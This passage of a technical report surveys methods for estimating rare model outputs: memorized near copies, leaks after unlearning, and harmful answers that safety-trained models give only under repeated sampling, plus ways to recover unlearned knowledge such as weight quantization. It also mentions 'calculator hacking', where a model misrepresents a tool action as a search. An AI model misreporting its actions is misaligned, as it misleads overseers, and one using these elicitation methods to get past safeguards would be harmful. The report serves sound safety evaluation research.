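If each answer has a 0.1 percent chance of being a near copy, 100,000 answers would contain about 100 near copies, and the estimated probability would typically be off by about 10 percent of its true value. Cooper and colleagues also use roughly 100,000 answers for a reliable estimate at this probability.

A form of beam search, which follows several promising continuations at once, replaces sampling. At each step, the search extends each of 20 partial continuations with the 40 tokens that top-k allows, then keeps the 20 most probable of the resulting 800. At the last step, it returns all 800 complete continuations with their exact probabilities. The tester then adds up the probabilities of those within five token edits of the target, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token.

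The sum is a lower bound on the chance of a near copy, because the search may have dropped other near copies. The calculation involves no random draws, so repeating it gives the same result. It takes about as much computation as sampling 20 answers. In one test where near copies had a combined probability of about 1 percent, a sample of 20 answers contained none, while the bound was 89 percent of the value estimated from 10,000 samples.

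Beam search works well here because a memorized passage must stay close to the model's first choices. For 50 tokens to have a combined probability of at least 0.001, their geometric mean must be at least about 0.87. A token that is not the model's first choice has a probability of at most one half, so such a passage can contain no more than nine of them. The search can still fail if a very unlikely token comes early, because it may drop the correct continuation before likelier tokens raise its rank. Unlearning can create this pattern by suppressing the opening of an answer, so a bound of zero does not prove that the answer was removed.

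Cooper and colleagues applied the method to 10,000 Wikipedia sequences from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model. They counted a sequence as extractable if its probability was at least 0.001. The table shows the results.

| Method | Exact copies | Copies within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Beam search | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The usual greedy test for exact copies found less than a quarter of the sequences that beam search found when it allowed five edits. The beam-search figures are lower bounds. Wikipedia text written after the model's training gave rates near zero.

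For *The Great Gatsby* and Llama 2 70B, 1,606 sequences reached the 0.001 probability level only when near copies counted. The exact text of 1,289 of these sequences had zero probability under top-k, so a tester who scored only exact text would conclude that a user could never extract them.

A limit of five edits works better for long passages than for short facts, because a single edit can make a short fact wrong. For facts, the tester still needs an entailment score or a judge model.

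### Importance sampling for events defined by a judge

No one can list in advance all the answers that a judge would count as leaks, so neither teacher-forced scoring nor this form of beam search gives the total probability of a leak. If leaks are rare enough, ordinary sampling will almost certainly estimate that probability as zero, as Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) note in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*. Importance sampling instead draws answers from a related model in which leaks are common, then corrects for the difference between the two models.

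Let P(x) be the probability of a complete answer x under the model being tested and R(x) its probability under the related model. Let h(x) be 1 if the judge counts the answer as a leak and 0 if not. After drawing n answers x₁ to x_n from the related model, the tester calculates

$$\hat q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i)}{R(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

Each answer has weight P/R, so a leak that is 200 times as likely under the related model counts as 1/200 of a leak. The estimate is unbiased as long as the related model can produce every leak that the tested model can.

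Suppose the tested model leaks with probability 0.001, the related model leaks with probability 0.2, and every leak has the same weight, 0.005. In 500 draws from the related model, about 100 answers leak. Adding 100 weights of 0.005 and dividing by 500 gives 0.001, the correct probability. An estimate made this way has a typical error of about 9 percent. Ordinary sampling would need about 125,000 answers for the same precision, and 500 ordinary answers would contain no leak about 61 percent of the time.

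Real leaks have unequal weights, so the savings are smaller. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested the method on requests that a safe model should refuse. Their related model was a modified copy of the tested model that gave harmful answers more often, tuned to stay close enough to the original to keep the weights stable. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They report that 500 answers are enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

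The evidence is weaker for the rarest answers. Angell and colleagues checked most of their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, and an answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears about once in that many samples. Even ten harmful answers in 10,000 are consistent with any rate from about 0.05 to 0.18 percent. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their reference values are less reliable at very low probabilities. Their comparison also leaves out requests for which the ordinary samples contained no harmful answer.

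The method also needs more access than ordinary sampling. Angell and colleagues need the model's weights to create the modified copy, and any version of importance sampling needs the probability of each sampled answer under both models. A tester who can only read the model's answers therefore cannot use the method. The judge's mistakes also carry over to the estimate, and drawing more answers does not remove them.

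### When importance sampling misses leaks

Importance sampling can fail without an obvious sign. Suppose that a model can reveal a fact in two ways, each with probability 0.0005. The related model produces the first with probability 0.2 but the second with probability 0.00001. In 99.5 percent of runs of 500 draws, the second never appears, and the estimate is about half the true value. When it does appear, its weight is 50, and the estimate jumps to about 100 times the true value. The estimates average to the true value over many repetitions, but almost all of them are too low.

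Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. They also note that Angell and colleagues' approach needs examples of the event to build the related model, which may be hard to find when the event is very rare. Their method builds the related model without such examples. They tested it on events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, using models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. In the tests that were easiest to verify, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events below one in ten million. On the smaller model, with 128 answers per estimate, the 95th-percentile error was a factor of about 16, averaged over events this rare. That is accurate enough to distinguish one in ten million from one in a billion, but too rough for most comparisons between unlearning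 methods.

Dorman and colleagues use a different technique, which repeatedly cuts a finished text at some point, rewrites the rest and either keeps or rejects the new version. This selection favors texts with more extreme scores, and a later calculation corrects for the bias. They demonstrated the technique on a small model that writes children's stories. When Yang and colleagues tried it on events with probabilities below about 1 in 100,000, it found none of them.

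### Sampling more from promising beginnings

A tester can also avoid using the related model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, draw every token from the tested model but pause at intervals to sort the partial answers into groups. They copy answers in groups with few members and drop some from crowded groups. Each group's total weight stays the same, so the estimate is unbiased however they form the groups. The grouping affects only the precision, which is better when the groups separate partial answers likely to end in the event from those that are not. Their best versions used the model's internal activations early in the answer and the judge's score later, so those versions also need access to the model's internals.

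Liu and colleagues compared their method with that of Angell and colleagues on three harmful requests, using 1,024 answers per estimate and averaging over five runs. Liu's estimates were off by 14 to 26 percent, and Angell's by 31 to 129 percent. But these events were not very rare, with probabilities of 2.6, 3.8 and 0.25 percent. Averaging five ordinary samples of the same size would give typical errors of about 9, 7 and 28 percent. Ordinary sampling would therefore probably have been at least as accurate as Liu's method for the two more common events and about as accurate for the third.

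The test with a story-writing model involved a much rarer event, with a probability of about 1 in 80,000. The best version of the method was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. With 14,336 answers per run, it estimated the probability as zero in only 3 percent of runs, while ordinary sampling would do so in about 84 percent. The individual estimates still varied by more than the probability itself, so a single run could show that the event was possible but not measure its probability well.

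Sampling from the tested model also helps when the definition of a leak changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the score at which a story counted as toxic and reused the answers they had already drawn. The importance-sampling estimates were up to 58 percent off, because that method's related model had concentrated on the original, narrower event. The versions of their own method that used internal activations stayed within 3 percent. A tester who later replaces word overlap with an entailment score would face the same problem when reusing importance samples.

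For unlearning, the model from before the unlearning is a natural choice for the related model. The developer already has it, and it often gives the removed answers. On TOFU, for example, the original model leaked in 30.8 percent of answers at T = 1 and p = 1. Under-coverage would still be a risk, because an unlearned model may leak the answer after wording that the original would almost never produce. BLUR-NPO began its greedy answer to the bus-route question with "Glory be to God", and samples from the original model would probably miss any leak that followed such an opening. A tester could check for this by also sampling directly from the unlearned model and looking for leaks to which the original model gives very little probability.

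## Harmful answers that appear only after repeated sampling

Safety training teaches a model to refuse certain requests but does not erase the knowledge needed to answer them. Like unlearning, it makes unwanted answers less likely, so a test that samples only one answer per request can miss them.

### Ten thousand answers to the same request

To measure how much such a test misses, Angell and colleagues gave five open models with safety training 313 plainly worded harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a set of questions that a safe model should refuse. For each request, they compared one greedy answer with 10,000 answers sampled at T = 1. A judge model gave every answer one of five scores from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful answer.

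| Model | Greedy answer | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These percentages are the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts. For Llama-3.1-8B, that was about 232 of the 313 requests. As few as 232 harmful answers out of 3.13 million, or about 0.007 percent, could produce that result. The true share of harmful answers is probably much higher, because some requests often get harmful answers. In a subset of 100 requests, 11 got at least one harmful answer from this model within 100 attempts.

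*An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) reports that much of the increase in observed harm comes from going from a small to a moderate number of answers, and concludes that moderate sampling is often sufficient. Angell and colleagues found a different pattern. Within 100 attempts, Phi-4 gave a harmful answer to 5 percent of the requests in the subset and Qwen2.5-7B to 17 percent, far lower shares than after 10,000 attempts. Moderate sampling finds the requests that fail often, but it would miss most of those that failed at least once in the full 10,000 attempts.

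The rate also depends on the wording. Angell and colleagues had another language model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of almost every request, and the estimated chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. When they used the most harmful paraphrase of each request in the subset, the share that produced a harmful answer within 100 attempts rose from 11 to 61 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Picking the worst of 25 versions exaggerates the effect of a typical rewording, but the rate for one wording still poorly predicts what happens when many people ask the same question in their own words.

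### Refusals that change with seed and temperature

Some refusals change after only a few repeated answers. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests. Each model answered every request 20 times without truncation, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A seed is the number that starts the software's random-number generator, so a new seed normally gives a new draw. A judge model labeled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Between 18 and 28 percent of the requests, depending on the model, received more than one label across their 20 answers.

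For each temperature, the next table shows the share of requests whose five answers did not all have the same label.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

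Verdicts changed most often at T = 1, yet full compliance was lowest there, at 3.0 percent of answers. Verdicts can vary more even as average compliance falls. Suppose a model always complies with one request and always refuses another at T = 0, but at T = 1 complies with the first 40 percent of the time and the second 10 percent of the time. Average compliance falls from 50 to 25 percent, but five answers to the first request now include both compliance and refusal 91 percent of the time, and five answers to the second do so 41 percent of the time. In NPO's results on TOFU, leaks likewise spread over more questions while the average barely changed.

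Larsen also suggests that compliance may be low because answers at T = 1 are too incoherent to help anyone. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, counts an answer as a failure unless it is both safe and coherent, so gibberish fails. Under that rule, a higher temperature can raise the failure rate without producing more harm.

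Many of the verdict changes in Larsen's experiment were also mild, only between refusal and partial compliance. On average, 24.9 percent of requests changed verdict across the 20 answers when the three labels were counted separately, but only 11.4 percent did when partial compliance counted as refusal. Requests for copyrighted text were the least stable, and models complied with them most often. Larsen suggests this is because it is unclear whether reproducing such text is harmful.

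Sampling 20 answers to a request usually reveals only fairly frequent failures. A request that produces a harmful answer 1 percent of the time has an 82 percent chance of producing none in 20 attempts, so Larsen's experiment would miss most of the rare failures that Angell and colleagues found.

### Why verdicts change at temperature zero

At T = 0 the software uses greedy decoding, so all five seeds should produce the same text. But the five answers matched exactly on 73.4 percent of requests for Llama 3.1 8B and on only 17.6 percent for Qwen 2.5 7B.

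Larsen considers rounding in computer arithmetic the likely cause. A graphics processor rounds as it adds, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change a logit. The order can vary with how the software groups requests. If two tokens are nearly tied, the change can swap their ranks, and the two texts may then diverge completely.

The judge is a second cause, because it ran at a temperature of 1 and could give the same text different labels. Larsen checked the requests whose five greedy answers were identical, where any disagreement must come from the judge. The judge gave mixed labels to 1 of 643 such requests for Llama 3.1 8B and to 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

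At least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 changed verdicts at T = 0 therefore came from the judge alone. If the judge were equally inconsistent on the other 722 requests, it would account for about 51 of the 81. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same calculation gives one or two out of about 45, so most of that model's changed verdicts probably reflect real differences in the text.

### How judge errors accumulate

A judge's mistakes matter more when one harmful answer is enough to count a request as a failure. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags a fraction f of its safe answers. The chance of at least one false alarm in 10,000 answers to a request is 1 − (1 − f)^10,000. This is 9.5 percent if the judge makes one error per 100,000 answers, 63 percent at one per 10,000, and almost 100 percent at one per 1,000. A judge that is right about 99.99 percent of safe answers could therefore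 make the model appear to fail on most requests.

The Olmo-3 result limits how much of the harm reported in Angell and colleagues' table could come from the judge wrongly flagging safe answers. For 17.9 percent of requests, the judge flagged at least one of Olmo-3's 10,000 answers. Even if all those flags were wrong and the judge erred equally often on every request, its error rate would be only about 1 in 50,000 answers. At that rate, false flags would account for about 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 74 percentage points. This assumes that the judge is equally accurate on both models, which may not be true.

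*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives reason to doubt it. The study collected 6,642 human labels for answers that a StrongREJECT judge, the kind Angell and colleagues used, had scored above 0.5. The labelers found many of these answers harmless, even though they counted an answer as harmful if it tried to comply but gave instructions that would not work. The accuracy of four other judges varied with the model, the type of request and the way the tester had obtained the answer. On average, they did only slightly better than chance.

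For that last result, the human labelers saw only answers that one judge had already flagged. This leaves out the many plain refusals that a judge can easily recognize, so the result does not mean that judges are nearly random on ordinary answers. Most of the attack methods in the study also distort the text in ways that a plainly worded request does not. The study shows that a flagged answer needs checking, but it does not give a false-positive rate for the 313 requests.

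Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes, but they report no human check of the flagged answers and no correction for false positives. One of their printed examples, scored 0.75, begins with a warning and a promise of general steps, but the printed text ends before any steps appear. The large increases in their table are good evidence that repeated sampling finds more harmful answers, but the exact percentages are less certain.

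In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), unchanged requests had low success rates when the model was sampled once and much higher reported rates when it was sampled 100 times. Some of the answers counted as successes were incoherent text containing words related to the request, which weakens the result.

Larsen compared two judges on about 35,000 answers. They agreed on 89.1 percent, mostly on refusals. At least one judge labeled 3,453 answers as full compliance, but both did so for only 1,417 (41 percent). When Larsen kept only the answers on which the judges agreed, the share of requests whose verdict changed from one answer to the next fell from 26.8 to 17.5 percent. That difference does not measure judge error, because dropping disputed answers also removes some that really were borderline.

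*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends requiring several flagged answers before counting a request as producing harm, and multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are truly harmful. If the judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, requiring three flags in 10,000 answers cuts the chance of a false alarm from 63 to 8 percent. But this requirement misses real harm that occurs at the same rate just as often. Reading the flagged answers avoids this problem, and when a request has only a few flags among 10,000 answers, reading them takes little work compared with generating the answers.

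### From a rate per answer to harm per day

A failure too rare for one user to notice can still occur regularly in a large service. If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, a service that handles a million queries a day will produce one harmful answer a day on average. At a billion queries a day, the average is 1,000.

If the queries are independent and harmful answers average one a day, a given day has a 37 percent chance of none, a 37 percent chance of exactly one and a 26 percent chance of more than one. Angell and colleagues use the same example but equate the chance of at least one harmful answer with the expected number, 1. The chance is 63 percent, and the two are approximately equal only when the expected number is much smaller than 1. Broadwater notes that outputs from a deployed system may be correlated, for instance through shared conditions on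 the server. The average would still be one a day, but the harmful answers could come in clusters.

The one-in-a-million rate is an average over all queries. It could arise if one query in 10,000 asked for something harmful and the model gave a harmful answer to 1 percent of those. To estimate the number of harmful answers in a real service, evaluators therefore need to know what its users ask. They cannot learn this from a benchmark containing only harmful requests.

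### Forecasting the riskiest queries

A developer usually tests far fewer queries than the model will receive after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict the risk at the larger scale. They call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behavior its elicitation probability. If n different queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to p_n and each gets one answer, the chance of at least one failure is

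$$P = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

The total can be large even if every individual probability is small, but the riskiest queries often contribute most of it. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n,

$$-\ln Q(n) = A\,n^{-s}$$

where A and s are constants. They fit the curve to the ten riskiest queries in the test and extend it to larger n. For example, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. Multiplying n by ten has cut the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third. Cutting it by a third twice more gives a forecast of about 0.2 percent for one query in 10,000 and about 1.7 percent for one in 100,000.

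The method was tested on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When 900 queries were used to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value, and 72 percent were across a wider range of test sizes. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries. A forecast that is too low may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

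Most of these tests used teacher forcing to score one fixed harmful text, so they did not count harmful answers worded differently. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers per query and checked them for a keyword. The average error for the riskiest query in that test was a factor of about 1.5.

However, a language model wrote all the queries, and the test queries came from the same source as the larger set they were meant to predict. Real users may ask different questions and may change them in response to a new model. The forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, while a service with billions of queries a day would require extrapolating much further.

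### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tested a way to forecast a new model's misbehavior from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying information, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. A grader model measured how often these replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehavior, and they used those rates as forecasts. After the new model's release, they graded its real conversations in the same way. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

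The method needs only one reply per conversation. The expected number of failures depends on the average failure rate across all traffic, and one random reply to each of many representative conversations gives an unbiased estimate of that average. More replies to the same conversation would improve the estimate for that conversation but add no information about others.

The table gives some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. Williams and colleagues revised their forecasts after the model's release but before they looked at the outcomes.

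| Behavior | Forecast | Rate after release |
|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for calculator hacking, in which a model uses a web browsing tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search, was too low by a factor of 21, mainly because the simulation did not reproduce the real service closely enough. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the forecasts.

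Overall, the simulation did about as well as assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviors, and a statistical test found no evidence that it was better on average. The simulation was more useful when behavior changed. Among disallowed-content rates that changed by at least half between releases, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, was right in 7 of the 13.

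OpenAI states that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At a million messages a day, a behavior just below that limit would still occur almost five times a day. The one-in-a-million failure in the earlier example is five times rarer than the limit, and a sample of 700,000 replies would have about an even chance of missing it. Williams and colleagues warn that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the bias, as in importance sampling.

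The traffic in the study also excluded business accounts, users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for model improvement, and software that uses the models through OpenAI's API. The forecasts may therefore not apply to automated use, where a program can easily send the same request thousands of times.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, also note that deployment simulation loses precision for rare events. Their alternative starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme responses, searches for similar prompts with even more extreme responses, and repeats the process in stages. If each stage keeps the top tenth, a response that takes four stages to reach has a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The method needs as few as 200 queries. However, they tested it on overlong and repetitive responses, not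 harmful ones, and used artificial prompts and greedy decoding. They caution that these probabilities are useful for comparing models under the same conditions but do not estimate how often a behavior will occur in real use.

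## False alarms and missed knowledge in sampling tests

Repeated sampling gives a model more chances to guess removed content as well as to reveal it. The retrained reference model for TOFU never saw the 20 authors in the forget set, yet Reisizadeh and colleagues measured a leak@1 of 0.169 for it at T = 1 and p = 1, and a leak@128 of 0.622. It therefore gave an acceptable answer to about 249 of the 400 questions within 128 attempts. The original model scored 0.288 and 0.886. A tester needs the reference model's scores to separate surviving knowledge from guesses.

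The reference model's guesses are well informed because it trained on questions and answers about the other 180 authors, which taught it the benchmark's phrasing and common kinds of answer. In *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026), ten general-purpose models with no training on the benchmark all scored 0 percent on 100 TOFU questions. Different scoring may explain part of the gap, but using a model that has never seen TOFU as the reference would probably make guessing look much harder than it is. Outside benchmarks, testers rarely have a proper reference model because retraining is expensive.

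### Correcting for guesses

A simple correction places each method on a scale between the retrained model and the original one:

$$\text{share of gap} = \frac{L_k(\text{method}) - L_k(\text{retrained})}{L_k(\text{original}) - L_k(\text{retrained})}$$

L_k is leak@k. At 0 percent, the unlearned model leaks as much as a model that never saw the content, and at 100 percent it leaks as much as it did before unlearning. Reisizadeh and colleagues do not report the values in this table, which are calculated from their published scores. The greedy column uses the same formula with their greedy scores.

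| Method | Greedy answer | k = 1 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 82% | 77% | 81% |
| NPO+ENT | 65% | 65% | 54% |
| NPO | 41% | 31% | 47% |
| BLUR-NPO | 5% | −50% | −27% |

There is still evidence of leakage for GradDiff, which retains about four fifths of the gap on every measure. The evidence is weaker for NPO, which leaks on about 298 questions within 128 attempts, only about 49 more than the reference model. BLUR-NPO's average score is below the reference model's at both values of k, so that average is no evidence that it retained anything about the authors.

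The correction also shrinks the difference between greedy decoding and repeated sampling. NPO's raw score rises from 19.0 percent for one greedy answer to 74.5 percent for the best of 128 random ones, while its corrected score rises only from 41 to 47 percent. A model with no knowledge of the authors shows most of the same raw increase. A greedy test that included the reference model would already have shown that NPO retained a substantial part of the content.

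NPO's corrected score rises from 31 to 47 percent as the number of random answers increases. This suggests that NPO made many answers rarer without removing them. If it had left a random third of the questions untouched and completely erased the rest, the corrected score would be about a third at every k, because leak@k is an average over questions. If the noise is similar to that in the 25 repetitions on another TOFU model, the two percentages have standard errors of about 1 and 3 points, too small to explain the rise. These standard errors do not include differences between training runs, and a second retrained model might guess differently.

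At very large k the correction becomes unreliable, because the original and retrained models both approach a score of 1, so the gap between them closes. The gap is widest at k = 32, at 0.283, and narrows to 0.264 by k = 128.

A score below the reference model's at small k can also be misleading. LoUK's leak@1 is 0.049, less than a third of the reference model's, but its leak@128 is 0.602, close to the reference model's 0.622. The last doubling of k added 0.12 to LoUK's score and 0.06 to the reference model's. If the next doubling added the same amounts, LoUK would score higher than the reference model at k = 256.

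Averages can hide leaks on individual questions too. On a question about the subject of an author's books, one of BLUR-NPO's 128 answers correctly gave leadership, while the reference model's most revealing answer was psychology. BLUR-NPO leaked more than the reference model on this question, although it leaked less on average.

With 200 answers from each model, a tester could compare the models question by question. If both models leaked at the same rate and produced five leaks between them on a question, all five would come from the unlearned model about 3 percent of the time. Across 400 questions, chance alone could produce several such results, so the tester would need a stricter standard for any single question.

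### Which answers a model can guess

Some answers are easy for the reference model to guess and others are nearly impossible, so its leak rate varies greatly between questions. The standard deviation, calculated from leak@1 and leak@2, is 0.27, which is larger than the average leak rate of 0.169.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025), a study of facts that models encode but do not express, classifies a question as easy to guess if it has few possible answers and the same answer fits many subjects, as with capital cities, professions and types of music. A person's spouse is hard to guess, since billions of people are possible answers. By this standard, TOFU's questions about an author's genre are easy, and so is one about an author's gender identity. If a model guesses the right genre once in ten attempts on average, it will almost certainly do so within 128 attempts. A name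 with a chance of 1 in 10,000 per attempt has a 1.3 percent chance of appearing in the same number of attempts.

In the MUSE-News example, the number that replaced bus route 666 is probably easier to guess than it looks, because 669 differs from 666 by only one digit. The reference model gave a string of codes followed by the names of parts of the United Kingdom under greedy decoding, but it gave 669 when sampled. GradDiff, NPO and BLUR-NPO also produced 669 within 64 attempts, so the number's appearance does not show that any of them retained the article.

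The number of times each model produced 669 would be more informative than the maximum, which is the same whether a model answers correctly once or 30 times. If an unlearned model gave 30 correct answers out of 64 and the reference model gave one, that would be strong evidence of surviving knowledge.

A reference model may also know an answer legitimately. One MUSE-News question asks how many job cuts Vodafone has announced over the next three years. At T = 0.8 and p = 1, the most revealing of the reference model's 128 answers gave the correct figure, 11,000. The model could have guessed, but the figure could also have appeared in an article it trained on, since several articles often cover the same news about a large company.

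Models are much less likely to produce long exact strings by accident. Hayes and colleagues tested this by comparing the Enron emails in Pythia 2.8B's training data with 10,000 unseen emails from a 2007 spam-filtering dataset. In one comparison, an email counted as extractable if the model had at least a 10 percent chance of producing its exact 50-token continuation within a given number of attempts. Even with a very large number of attempts, fewer than 1 percent of the unseen emails were extractable, compared with more than 5 percent of the training emails. The rate for unseen emails stayed close to zero up to 50,000 attempts.

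When Hayes and colleagues required a 90 percent chance of an exact match within 500,000 attempts, 0.3 percent of unseen emails and 4.4 percent of training emails met the requirement. An email that only just meets it has a probability of about 5 in a million per attempt, or 0.06 percent over 128 attempts. Guessing can therefore explain very few exact matches of this length in a test of ordinary size. However, the unseen emails are a less precise control than a retrained model, because spam and business emails differ in style and may not be equally predictable.

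### Why the maximum magnifies scoring errors

Some of the apparent guesses may be scoring errors. They accumulate over many attempts, as a judge's mistakes do in tests for harmful answers.

Gekhman and colleagues tested their judge model on questions about which company made a product. It graded 99.76 percent of the answers correctly and accepted every correct one, but only 90.76 percent of the answers it accepted were correct. These figures imply that it accepted about 1 in 400 wrong answers. If such errors were independent, the judge would accept at least one of 128 wrong answers 27 percent of the time. But a judge is likely to repeat a mistake whenever the same wrong answer appears, which would concentrate the errors in fewer questions. Exact string matching avoided false acceptances but missed more than 80 percent of the correct answers.

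The correction for guessing can remove some of these errors. If the scoring rule wrongly accepts the same fraction f of safe answers from every model, each model's safe share shrinks by a factor of (1 − f)^k. This factor cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the correction. If the models write differently, f can differ between them, and the factors no longer cancel. Word overlap, for instance, gives higher scores to a damaged model that rambles than to a reference model that replies in one short sentence.

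### Knowledge that 1,000 answers miss

Sampling can also miss knowledge that a model has. Gekhman and colleagues asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. For each question, they took one greedy answer and drew 1,000 more at T = 1. On 56 percent of the questions, every answer was wrong.

They then added the correct answer to the list of candidates and ranked them all with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations for a question and a proposed answer. They had trained the probe on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones. The probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate on 9 percent of all questions, even though the model had not produced the correct answer once. The figure fell to 7.2 percent when they counted only cases where the model also gave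 the correct answer a probability below 1 percent.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58 bus. Gemma 2, one of the three models, gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. The model never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked that answer first. This case is less extreme than those in the 9 percent because the model sometimes answered "Volvo", which the judge also accepted.

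The strength of this evidence depends on how many wrong candidates were ranked against the correct answer. The 9 percent is about one in six of the questions on which sampling failed. A random ranking would also put the correct answer first one time in six if there were five wrong candidates, but one time in 51 if there were 50. A preference for answers that the model finds likely cannot explain the result. The correct examples in the probe's training data were the models' own greedy answers, so the probe might have learned such a preference, but it would then have ranked near the bottom an answer the model never produced.

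The same experiment also shows the risk of false alarms. On average, the greedy answer was right on 21.2 percent of questions, while at least one of the 1,000 sampled answers was right on 44.3 percent. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the models may have guessed some of the correct answers that the probe failed to identify. A correct sample may therefore be a lucky guess, and repeated sampling can also miss answers that the model knows.

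A model that fails to produce an answer in 1,000 attempts may still produce it in another. By the calculation used earlier for samples without leaks, the 95 percent upper bound on the probability of producing it is 0.3 percent per attempt.

### Sampling compared with other ways to recover knowledge

Nobody had tried to remove knowledge from the models in that study. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared sampling with two other ways of recovering knowledge from unlearned models. The sampling test drew five answers per question at T = 0.8 and p = 0.95, and counted a question as recovered if at least one answer was correct. The second method, quantization, rounds the model's weights to 4-bit numbers. Unlearning often changes the weights by less than the rounding step, so rounding can undo the change. The third method repeats key words in the prompt, on the theory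 that unlearning mainly reduces the model's attention to them.

The table shows results for gradient ascent, NPO and RMU. Each percentage is the share of direct questions that the model had apparently forgotten but answered correctly under the recovery method.

| Model | Unlearning method | Sampling | Quantization | Repeated key words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gradient ascent | 42.4% | 85.7% | 51.9% |
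| Llama-3.1-8B | NPO | 49.2% | 82.3% | 30.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RMU | 73.5% | 59.2% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | Gradient ascent | 18.0% | 79.7% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | NPO | 29.8% | 82.1% | 25.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | RMU | 32.1% | 27.6% | 35.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | Gradient ascent | 82.6% | 77.7% | 95.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | NPO | 39.0% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | RMU | 33.7% | 17.9% | 28.9% |

On Qwen3-14B after unlearning by gradient ascent, quantization recovered 79.7 percent of the answers and sampling recovered 18.0 percent. Sampling therefore missed answers that the quantized model gave with greedy decoding, and these made up at least 61.7 percent of the total. Across all 18 combinations of model and unlearning method in the study, however, sampling recovered more in nine, quantization in eight, and they tied in one.

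With only five attempts, a question that leaks 13 percent of the time has an even chance of showing no leak. The recovery rate also includes no correction for guessing. This matters most for the study's indirect questions, whose answers Qian and colleagues found were often easier to recover than answers to direct ones. One indirect question asks on which continent a person held citizenship. A model that picked from six continents at random would have a 60 percent chance of being right at least once in five attempts.

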